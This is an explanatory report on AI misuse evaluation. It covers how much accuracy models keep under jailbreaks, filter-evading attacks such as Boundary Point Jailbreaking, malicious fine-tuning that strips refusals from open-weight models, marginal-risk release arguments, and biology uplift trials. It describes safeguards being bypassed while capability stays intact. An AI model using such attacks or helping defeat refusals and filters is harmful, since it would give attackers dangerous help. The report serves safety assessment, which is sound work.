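The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. The last column is the average tax across the five tests. The team ran Opus 4.6 a second time with maximum thinking, the setting that lets the model reason before it answers.

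| Model | WMDP-Bio | ProtocolQA | VCT | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Average tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 53.7 → 37.5 | 47.9 → 32.7 | 57.6 → 39.7 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 33.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 62.0 → 51.1 | 58.3 → 38.6 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 18.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 11.8 |
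| Opus 4.6 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 67.6 → 64.6 | 70.8 → 62.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9 → 87.8 | 66.7 → 66.7 | 71.9 → 67.4 | 97.0 → 73.2 | 92.4 → 87.3 | 7.7 |

The average share of accuracy lost under a jailbreak fell with every step up in capability, from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. In percentage points, the loss fell from 20.4 to 7.1.

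The strongest configuration's average tax of 7.7% comes mostly from one small test, CloningScenarios, where it lost 23.8 points. Its average tax on the other four tests was about 3.5%. The baseline scores on CloningScenarios are all consistent with a set of 33 questions, so 97.0% means 32 correct answers, and the margin of error at 75% accuracy is about 15 points.

The tax can mislead because it can rise even when the jailbroken model becomes more accurate. On CloningScenarios, maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's tax from 17% to 25%, but it also raised the model's jailbroken accuracy from 62.7% to 73.2%. The tax rose only because accuracy without the jailbreak rose even more. An attacker cares about the remaining accuracy, and on every test the jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

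Part of the reason for the trend is that a model has to work out what a disguised question says before it can answer, and weaker models often can't. In a sample of GPQA Diamond answers from three of the models, reading the question correctly correlated strongly (0.79) with answering it correctly. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. On jailbreaks without a cipher, the tax was mostly below 10% by Sonnet 4, the next model up.

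This trend contradicts the finding by Nikolić and colleagues that Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar jailbreak taxes. The two studies used different attacks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Stronger models are better at reading ciphers, but no model can recover a number that a rephrased question has left out. The Llama models also came from one generation, and the largest scored only 13 points more than the smallest on the biology questions, so any effect of capability would have been harder to detect.

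The studies also count questions differently. Nikolić and colleagues included only the questions that the jailbroken model answered in the required format. Zhu and colleagues counted every question, so a refusal lowered the score as much as a wrong answer did. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a jailbreak, but with one it answers only 50 and gets 40 right. The first method shows no loss of accuracy, because 40 out of 50 is still 80%. The second shows a 50% loss, because 40 correct answers is half the original 80. Comparing percentages from the two studies directly can therefore be misleading.

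### Recall, reasoning and longer tasks

Averaged across models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP-Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Zhu and colleagues think the difference comes from how much reasoning each test requires. To measure this, they tested the models without a jailbreak and compared each one's score when it answered immediately with its best score when it could reason first. Reasoning added 1.1 points on WMDP-Bio, which is almost purely a test of recall, 6.8 on ProtocolQA, 7.5 on VCT, 17.2 on CloningScenarios and 24.7 on GPQA Diamond.

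For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ranking the five tests by how much reasoning they involve gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share of accuracy lost under the jailbreak, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was weaker for Sonnet 4 (0.60) and for Haiku 4.5 (0.30), which lost heavily on every test. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost a smaller share of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond than on VCT. The team calls the pattern suggestive, which seems right. With five tests, a correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings agree except for one swapped pair of neighbours. All three 0.90 results also come from the same five tests, which differ in subject, length and format as well as in reasoning.

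A plausible reason to expect this, which the study did not test, is that a jailbreak may take up some of the capacity the model would otherwise use to reason, and small errors then build up from one step to the next. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps, and a jailbreak lowers the chance of success at each step from 99% to 96%. Accuracy on a one-step recall question would fall by 3%, while the chance of completing the whole task would fall from 90% to 66%, a loss of more than a quarter. This calculation assumes that the model never notices and corrects its mistakes, though capable models often do.

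WMDP-Bio's answer options may also make the loss look smaller than it is. In half of the ten ways of asking, the model first worked on the jailbroken question and then saw the options in ordinary text. A model that had misunderstood the question could still pick the most plausible option, and some of Haiku 4.5's 55.1% could have come from such guesses.

Real misuse would seldom consist of a single recall question, so Zhu and colleagues also tested longer work. They gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent, a model that can search, use tools and delegate to copies of itself. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, which brings it down to about 35%. Refusals should account for little of this loss, because the agent used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, one without refusals. The same model lost 8% to 15% of its score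 on the question-and-answer tests.

The researchers call this experiment preliminary. They had to adapt jailbreaks from single-question attacks to a long task without knowing the best way to do it. The agents using ciphers followed the required format in only 28% to 77% of their turns on average, so a monitor would probably have caught these runs. The tax ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak. The 40% figure is good evidence that a recall score can understate the loss, but not that a determined attacker would lose that much.

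### The attacks that get through

Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the filters that Anthropic now uses, so the average accuracy loss mainly reflects attacks that would fail against the real product. A developer needs to know the loss under the few that would succeed.

With one of the jailbreaks, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy. The team also tried every jailbreak with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that Anthropic protects with these filters, and this attack got 92% to 100% of the exchanges past the filter. The next most successful jailbreak got past it 84% of the time on two of the three models, but reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some ciphers also got through often, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

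Across 135 variants of the automated attack, Zhu and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.07) between success against the filter and accuracy lost. This gives defenders little reason to expect that attacks will damage the model more as attackers tune them to fool the filter.

The team concludes that safety cases for the most advanced models should not rely on the tax. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. The team adds that a risk assessment should not assume jailbroken models are less helpful to an attacker unless somebody has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

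The conclusion is reasonable even though it is stronger than some of the measurements behind it. A safety case that relies on jailbreaks reducing a model's accuracy fails if even one attack gets through and leaves the model's ability intact, and the study found one. The conclusion doesn't depend on the trend across models holding elsewhere, or on the correlation with reasoning being real.

The accuracy loss in actual misuse is much less certain. The team tested only five models, all from Anthropic, though it expects the trend to hold for other developers' models. The questions were harmless, and the team assumes that the losses carry over to harmful ones. The losses might be larger there, because a model that only partly complies with a dangerous request could still leave out details or answer vaguely, which it is unlikely to do on a harmless multiple-choice question.

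### Results on later models

A result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, suggests that the tax can be negligible in long tasks too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The search took more than 700,000 GPU hours. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of the card by the security company Penligent, OpenAI tried the strongest jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that involve hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the tax is 0.7% of the score without the jailbreak.

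This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks necessarily cause a large loss of accuracy on long tasks. It does not refute the 40% loss in biology, because the tasks were in a different field and the models came from different developers. But OpenAI evaluated an attack found through a very large search, while Zhu and colleagues adapted theirs from attacks on single questions. Much of the 40% loss may therefore reflect how little effort went into fitting the attacks to the task.

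The filters, by contrast, made a large difference. Penligent reports that with blocking on, the same attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI added protections against it. The 0% applies only to that attack. The UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release, often within hours, and these also appeared to preserve the model's performance. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers had inside information about the safeguards.

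OpenAI reports that its later model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would therefore fail more often, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how well the model performs when a jailbreak works.

Developers have no common way to combine these two measurements. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the company was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on the capability an attacker gains, the breadth of that gain, how easily somebody could turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. A small tax would presumably raise the capability score.

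## Developers' worst-case tests before releasing model weights

The filters that stopped most jailbreaks of Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol do not protect downloaded weights. Before publishing weights, a developer has to estimate what people could do with the model after changing it, and the usual safety figures help little. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model avoids unsafe replies in 98% to 99% of jailbreak tests. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), reports that a copy trained to comply with unsafe requests refused almost none of them and could still answer general science questions as well as before. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, describes a similar weakness in other models, saying that existing safety training has struggled to withstand more than a few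 dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Tests of dangerous knowledge can mislead too, because a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends that companies publish results from before and after they apply safeguards. The results with safeguards describe what most users of a chatbot will encounter, but the results from before safeguards matter more for an open-weight model because anyone with modest skill can return it to something like that state.

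### Removing refusals and adding skill

In a worst-case test, the developer acts as the attacker before releasing the model. Its staff privately alter the model to make it as dangerous as they can, then test the result. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning. It combines two different changes, training the model to stop refusing and training it to be better at biology or at breaking into computers.

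A developer can separate their effects by testing three versions of the model:

total rise = (score without refusals − score as released) + (score after skill training − score without refusals)

Suppose a model scores 0 on questions about Hallam's recipes because it declines them all. A copy without refusals scores 30, and a copy with further training in baking scores 36. The model already had the ability behind 30 of those 36 points, and an attacker can recover it with little effort. To get the last 6 points, the attacker needs good material on baking and the skill to train on it.

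OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in all three forms. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, had asked OpenAI to distinguish failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability.

### The assumed attacker and the comparison models

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but is much stronger than the attacker in most unlearning experiments. OpenAI also used its own most effective training methods, which few attackers could match.

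The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they also compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, it should also be below High.

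Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. One urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. Readers can therefore compare gpt-oss with o3 but can't tell how far either model is from the threshold. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published review, though METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

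### Four biology tests

The study used four main biology tests, each with a baseline from human experts. The table combines the baselines and results from the study and the model card.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that normally require hands-on experience | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
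| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert, with a higher baseline of 54% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the baseline |

The released model scored 0 on the free-response test because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the experts. The 0 clearly did not show that the model lacked the knowledge, and the released model's high score on WMDP's biology questions also suggests that it had it.

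On ProtocolQA, however, the model did worse than the median expert, even after OpenAI, partly at METR's urging, gave it extra training aimed at finding errors in procedures. Refusals cannot explain this result, because OpenAI checked that the model never refused on this test.

Removing refusals gives a user access to explanations the model could already write, but it does not teach the model to notice mistakes. A model might explain what cardamom does in a biscuit and still miss that the recipe sets the oven too low. The free-response test covers the second step from a score to harm, which is explaining an answer. Finding errors is closer to the third step, which is being useful in a real task. The same altered model scored above the experts on the free-response test but below them on finding errors, so a high score for restored answers is weak evidence of practical skill.

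However, ProtocolQA is also a written test, and with only 108 questions it has a margin of error of about 9 points. The assessment relied heavily on it because, as METR explains, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it and added TroubleshootingBench, whose 52 procedures come from scientists' own work and are not available online. The altered model also fell short of the expert level on TroubleshootingBench, which makes the ProtocolQA result more convincing.

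The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 scores higher on all four, probably because the study tested a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. The attack therefore mostly gave access to information already in the model or on the internet.

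### SecureBio's tests and the reduced biology data

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, which covered dangerous pathogens, common laboratory methods, virology troubleshooting and expertise that only a few specialists have. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. A lead that small is weak evidence of a real difference, since the virology test had only 101 questions and the test of rare expertise had only 70.

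SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and had people probe them by hand. According to the model card, SecureBio found overall that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek but remained below o3 in reliability and depth. The altered model compares less favorably with o3 in this overall finding than in the four test scores. This fits OpenAI's own results, where the altered model did best on questions that mainly require knowledge.

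OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers expected this cut to make the model worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. They removed the refusals from o4-mini too, and the two models scored similarly on biology, so the cut seems to have had little effect.

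Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. The evidence for this is weak, because the two models differ in other ways and the paper lists adding the filtered documents back as something that might increase the model's abilities. The result is also weak evidence against data filtering as a safeguard. A fact that appears in twenty documents will probably still be in several after half of them are removed, whereas the filter in *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove every document on its topic.

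### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity tests were of two kinds. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into deliberately vulnerable software and retrieve hidden text. In cyber ranges, it has to chain several steps to attack a simulated network.

After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and remained 3 points below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five ranges without help.

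The main reason is that gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability. Most of its failures also had little to do with cybersecurity. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Specialist training did not fix these general weaknesses. Better general-purpose models might not have them, and a developer could then release a much more dangerous model without anyone having tuned it for attacks.

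An attacker could also make more attempts at each challenge. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be feasible for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own machines, but on a live system so many failed attempts would probably attract attention.

### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI's decision to publish the weights did not depend only on the altered model being below High. The company also argued that the release would add little to what attackers already had. This is the argument from marginal risk, and it can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

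1. The altered model is about as capable as a realistic attacker could make it.
2. The tests measure the abilities that matter for causing harm.
3. Open-weight models that people can already download do about as well on these tests, and nobody can recall them.
4. A new model helps attackers only to the extent that it does better on such tests.
5. Publishing the new model therefore gives attackers little that they do not already have.

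OpenAI's strong training methods support the first premise, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the maximum. For example, their training data covered only some of the relevant skills, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. METR adds that its review did not consider actors with more resources than OpenAI assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own research and publishes the result. An attacker could then start from the company's version without paying for any of that work.

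On the second premise, most of the tests are harmless proxies, and ProtocolQA shows how much the results can change with the choice of test.

The evidence for the third premise is better. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. TroubleshootingBench was an exception, where even the unaltered gpt-oss did significantly better than the existing open models. The paper therefore says that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

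The fourth premise is the weakest. Wallace and colleagues note that models with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, or in how often they hallucinate. According to the model card, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. If a rival model with the same score needed a cluster of such processors, many people who could run gpt-oss-120b could not run the rival.

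A natural objection is that the comparison was unfair, because OpenAI altered its own model but not the open rivals. Write A for a model's score after malicious fine-tuning and U for its score as released:

added capability = A(new model) − A(best rival)

measured difference = A(new model) − U(best rival)

If fine-tuning makes a rival model less accurate, an attacker can go back to the original, so the score of the best version available to the attacker (A) is never lower than the rival's score as released (U). The measured difference can therefore overstate what the new model adds. If the altered new model scores 50, and the best rival scores 48 as released but would score 53 after the same treatment, the new model appears to add 2 points but adds nothing. Most of the rivals' results also came from tests without web browsing, and the researchers had to use jailbreaks to get free-response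 answers from them, which may have lowered the rivals' scores.

So this objection strengthens the marginal argument. But it also means that the study gives little evidence of how dangerous DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 could become, and a developer that uses the argument relies on those models for comparison. The calculation also assumes a serious attempt on the new model. A developer with weak methods, or little wish to find a problem, would underestimate A for its own model and could wrongly conclude that the release was safe.

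The more serious objection is that the baseline rises with each release. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds 3 points, each can say that its release changed little, but the level available to attackers has risen by 30 points. The baseline moved even during OpenAI's study. DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open rival when the study began, and Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through. SecureBio had compared the altered gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek and found gpt-oss generally better. In OpenAI's later comparisons, the two newer models were competitive with the altered gpt-oss, which made its release look less significant.

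Wallace and colleagues accept this objection. They say developers should consider absolute risk too, because a series of small increases could make open models dangerous without any one release standing out. Judging absolute risk requires a threshold that stays fixed when rival models improve. OpenAI intends its High level to be such a threshold, although METR could not see exactly where it is. In July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Open models have generally trailed closed ones by months, so comparisons with other open models alone would not have kept later releases below that level.

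The marginal argument therefore reasonably supports a single decision, but it would be a poor rule for every developer to follow indefinitely. OpenAI used it alongside an absolute limit.

### Inkling in July 2026

A year later, the American company Thinking Machines Lab used a similar argument for Inkling, an open-weight model that accepts text, images and sound. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), the company says its main question was whether the release would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". To address the weak premise about scores, it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use.

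Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and ran a fine-tuning study to estimate worst-case capabilities. FAR.AI tested chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

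Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) confirms that the assessment included versions with their refusals suppressed, but gives no scores for them, so readers cannot tell how capable those versions were or how they compared with altered rivals. Its safety scores are for the model as released. On StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, Inkling scored 98.6%, and all nine models in the comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. These scores barely separate the released models and don't show which would be the most dangerous without refusals.

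The card also illustrates the rising baseline. Inkling scored 87.2% on the science test GPQA Diamond, below several other open models, including Kimi K2.6 at 91.1%. A year earlier, gpt-oss-120b had scored 80.1%. Thinking Machines could truthfully say that Inkling was not ahead of other open models, even though open models had improved overall. GPQA Diamond measures general scientific ability, so the increase in hazardous ability may have been larger or smaller.

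Thinking Machines also proposes releasing models in stages, starting with options such as monitored access or fine-tuning on the company's machines, and widening access only when the evidence supports it. The company could still withdraw the model if the early stages revealed a problem.

### Tests of the strongest open models of 2026

Government institutes have also tested leading open-weight models, mostly for cyberattack ability. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%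 overall and that the top American models averaged 76.2%.

That gap soon no longer described the models people could download. Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges. Neither model completed the hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in this field, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, and it says this lag has broadly held. In OpenAI's 2025 study, gpt-oss could not complete a single range unaided. AISI used different ranges, so the results are not directly comparable, but the improvement is large.

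AISI recorded no refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro in this work, so removing refusals would have changed little, as with gpt-oss in cybersecurity. The released model's score therefore already covers that part of a worst-case test, but it doesn't include the effect of extra training in cyberattacks. OpenAI found that effect to be small, but it tested a much weaker model that was held back by general failings. Fine-tuning may improve Kimi K3.1 Pro more.

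Searches found no official test of a deliberately altered version of Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Inkling in either cybersecurity or biology, although some may exist. The lack of tests matters more in biology, where refusals can hide much of what a model knows, as gpt-oss's score of zero showed. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro compare two ways of training the model and do not cover an altered copy of the released version.

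The open models already available, which are the baseline for the next marginal-risk argument, have improved again. On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, an open-weight model that it ranks first among American open models on all seven coding tests it reports. On one of them, DeepSWE, Ergo scored 74.2% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 77.9%, while Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from the previous generation, scored 60.1%. These tests measure ordinary software work, but such work tends to expose the kind of general weaknesses, such as poor tool use, that held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity.

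## Trials of whether model answers help people do the work

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet. In uplift trials, researchers score how well people do the task, whereas developers' tests before release mostly score what the model writes. These trials give the most direct evidence on the last two of the four steps from a score to harm, which are that an explanation is useful in a real task and that a person completes the task.

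### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model that can supply Hallam's recipe helps people bake the biscuits. They recruit sixty people who have never baked and randomly assign each of them either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Before anyone starts, the researchers write down what counts as a successful biscuit. Tasters then judge each batch by that standard without knowing which group baked it.

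If people chose their own groups, keen cooks might choose the one with the model, and their biscuits would have been better anyway. A random draw spreads such differences fairly evenly across large groups, though often not across groups of five. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, also tried to give all three groups the same mix of experience with language models.

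The internet-only group shows how many people would have found the recipe on the web without the model. Choosing the outcome measure in advance stops researchers from picking whichever comparison happens to favour the model.

A benchmark gives the model a well-formed question, whereas a person using the model has to think of the question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. A model can also score 90% on facts that anybody could look up, and readers cannot tell this from the score alone.

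Researchers report uplift in several ways. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, then

difference = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If success rises from 5% to 17%, the difference is 12 points, the risk ratio is 3.4 and the odds ratio is 3.9.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

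Novices with models gave correct answers about three and a half times as often as those with only the internet, with adjusted accuracy of just over 17% compared with about 5%. The headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies, and its 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87. The effect is still large, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1.

The design is weaker than a reader would infer from the interval, and only 57 people took part. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the six sets of written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but the order followed a fixed pattern and was not random. The other 47, who could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each, and the team randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

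Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. On the virology test VCT, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts using the internet. On the eighth set, they scored 53.4% and the internet-only group scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The team had given everyone the research paper that the eighth set depended on, so the result fits the argument in *Deep Ignorance* that a model adds little for somebody who already has the source. The support is weak, though, because the team had accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

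Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. On a molecular biology test, the figures were 49.2% and 25.3%. The novices reached only about 70% of the models' own accuracy on the first test and about half on the second.

The same loss could follow a recovery attack. If an attack raises a model's accuracy on questions about Hallam's to 60%, a person using the model may still get far fewer right. They might leave out Hallam's, ask which spice usually goes into ginger biscuits, and get "cinnamon". Or they might get the correct answer, "cardamom", and reject it because a website disagrees. Restored accuracy is therefore closer to an upper limit on the user's accuracy than to a prediction of it.

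A model's own score is only a rough upper limit on how well novices do with its help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Working through a problem with a model may help more on this test than on others. However, a few participants had found some of the questions online, so the team stopped using the test early.

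Users might also learn to close the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring is a good strategy with an undamaged model, but it could be a bad one with an unlearned model that an attack has only partly repaired. RMU models, for example, often gave wrong and overconfident replies after attacks. Uplift from such a model could be smaller than its accuracy suggests, but these trials did not test that inference.

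### Eight weeks in a laboratory

From June to August 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

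Participants worked on five tasks with low-risk materials. Three core tasks together represented the laboratory work of making a virus, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a goal for each task and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions on how to reach the goals.

The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team registered its design before the work began and its statistical plan before learning the group assignments. It also lowered one success threshold after the study ended, but it still did not know the assignments, so it could not have chosen the change to favour either group.

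Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the model group would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759), so the main outcome gives no evidence of a benefit.

Active Site also gives the share of each group that completed each task, in per cent.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
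|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82 | 78 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the model group led on that task by 79.7% to 62.5%, which was significant (P = 0.025). But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and with enough comparisons, one will usually be significant by chance.

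People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group than of the group without models completed each of 21 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. An analysis that accounted for this gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

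Finally, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which let the results on each task inform the estimates for the others. The team estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that access helps at all. The team chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

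### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people completed them, so a few individuals could change the result. The risk ratio was 0.79, but three more completions in the model group would have raised it to 1.38.

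The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With an internet-only rate of 6.6%, the trial is compatible with a true rate for model users of about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial did not show uplift, but it would have missed a near-doubling of the success rate about two times in three, so it did not rule out a moderate uplift.

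The result counts against a very large effect. If the odds ratio of 4.16 from the computer-based study had held in the laboratory, about 23% of the model group would have finished, which is outside the interval. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed, but the two studies used models of the same generation. At least some of the advantage on written tasks seems to have disappeared in the laboratory.

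One possible reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up by practice or by watching somebody else. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also gave bad advice. For DNA assembly, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but both groups asked for the right materials about equally often.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found frequent wrong advice. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, repeating the trial with current models could show more uplift. Better advice would help less if participants mainly lacked manual skill.

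Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse, since some misuse would require only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But fewer than one in five people in either group managed the DNA or virus tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle over eight weeks.

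The conditions could have biased the estimate in either direction. Participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture. More practised users might have gained more, although heavy users were no more successful at growing cells. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often a novice could complete such a project alone.

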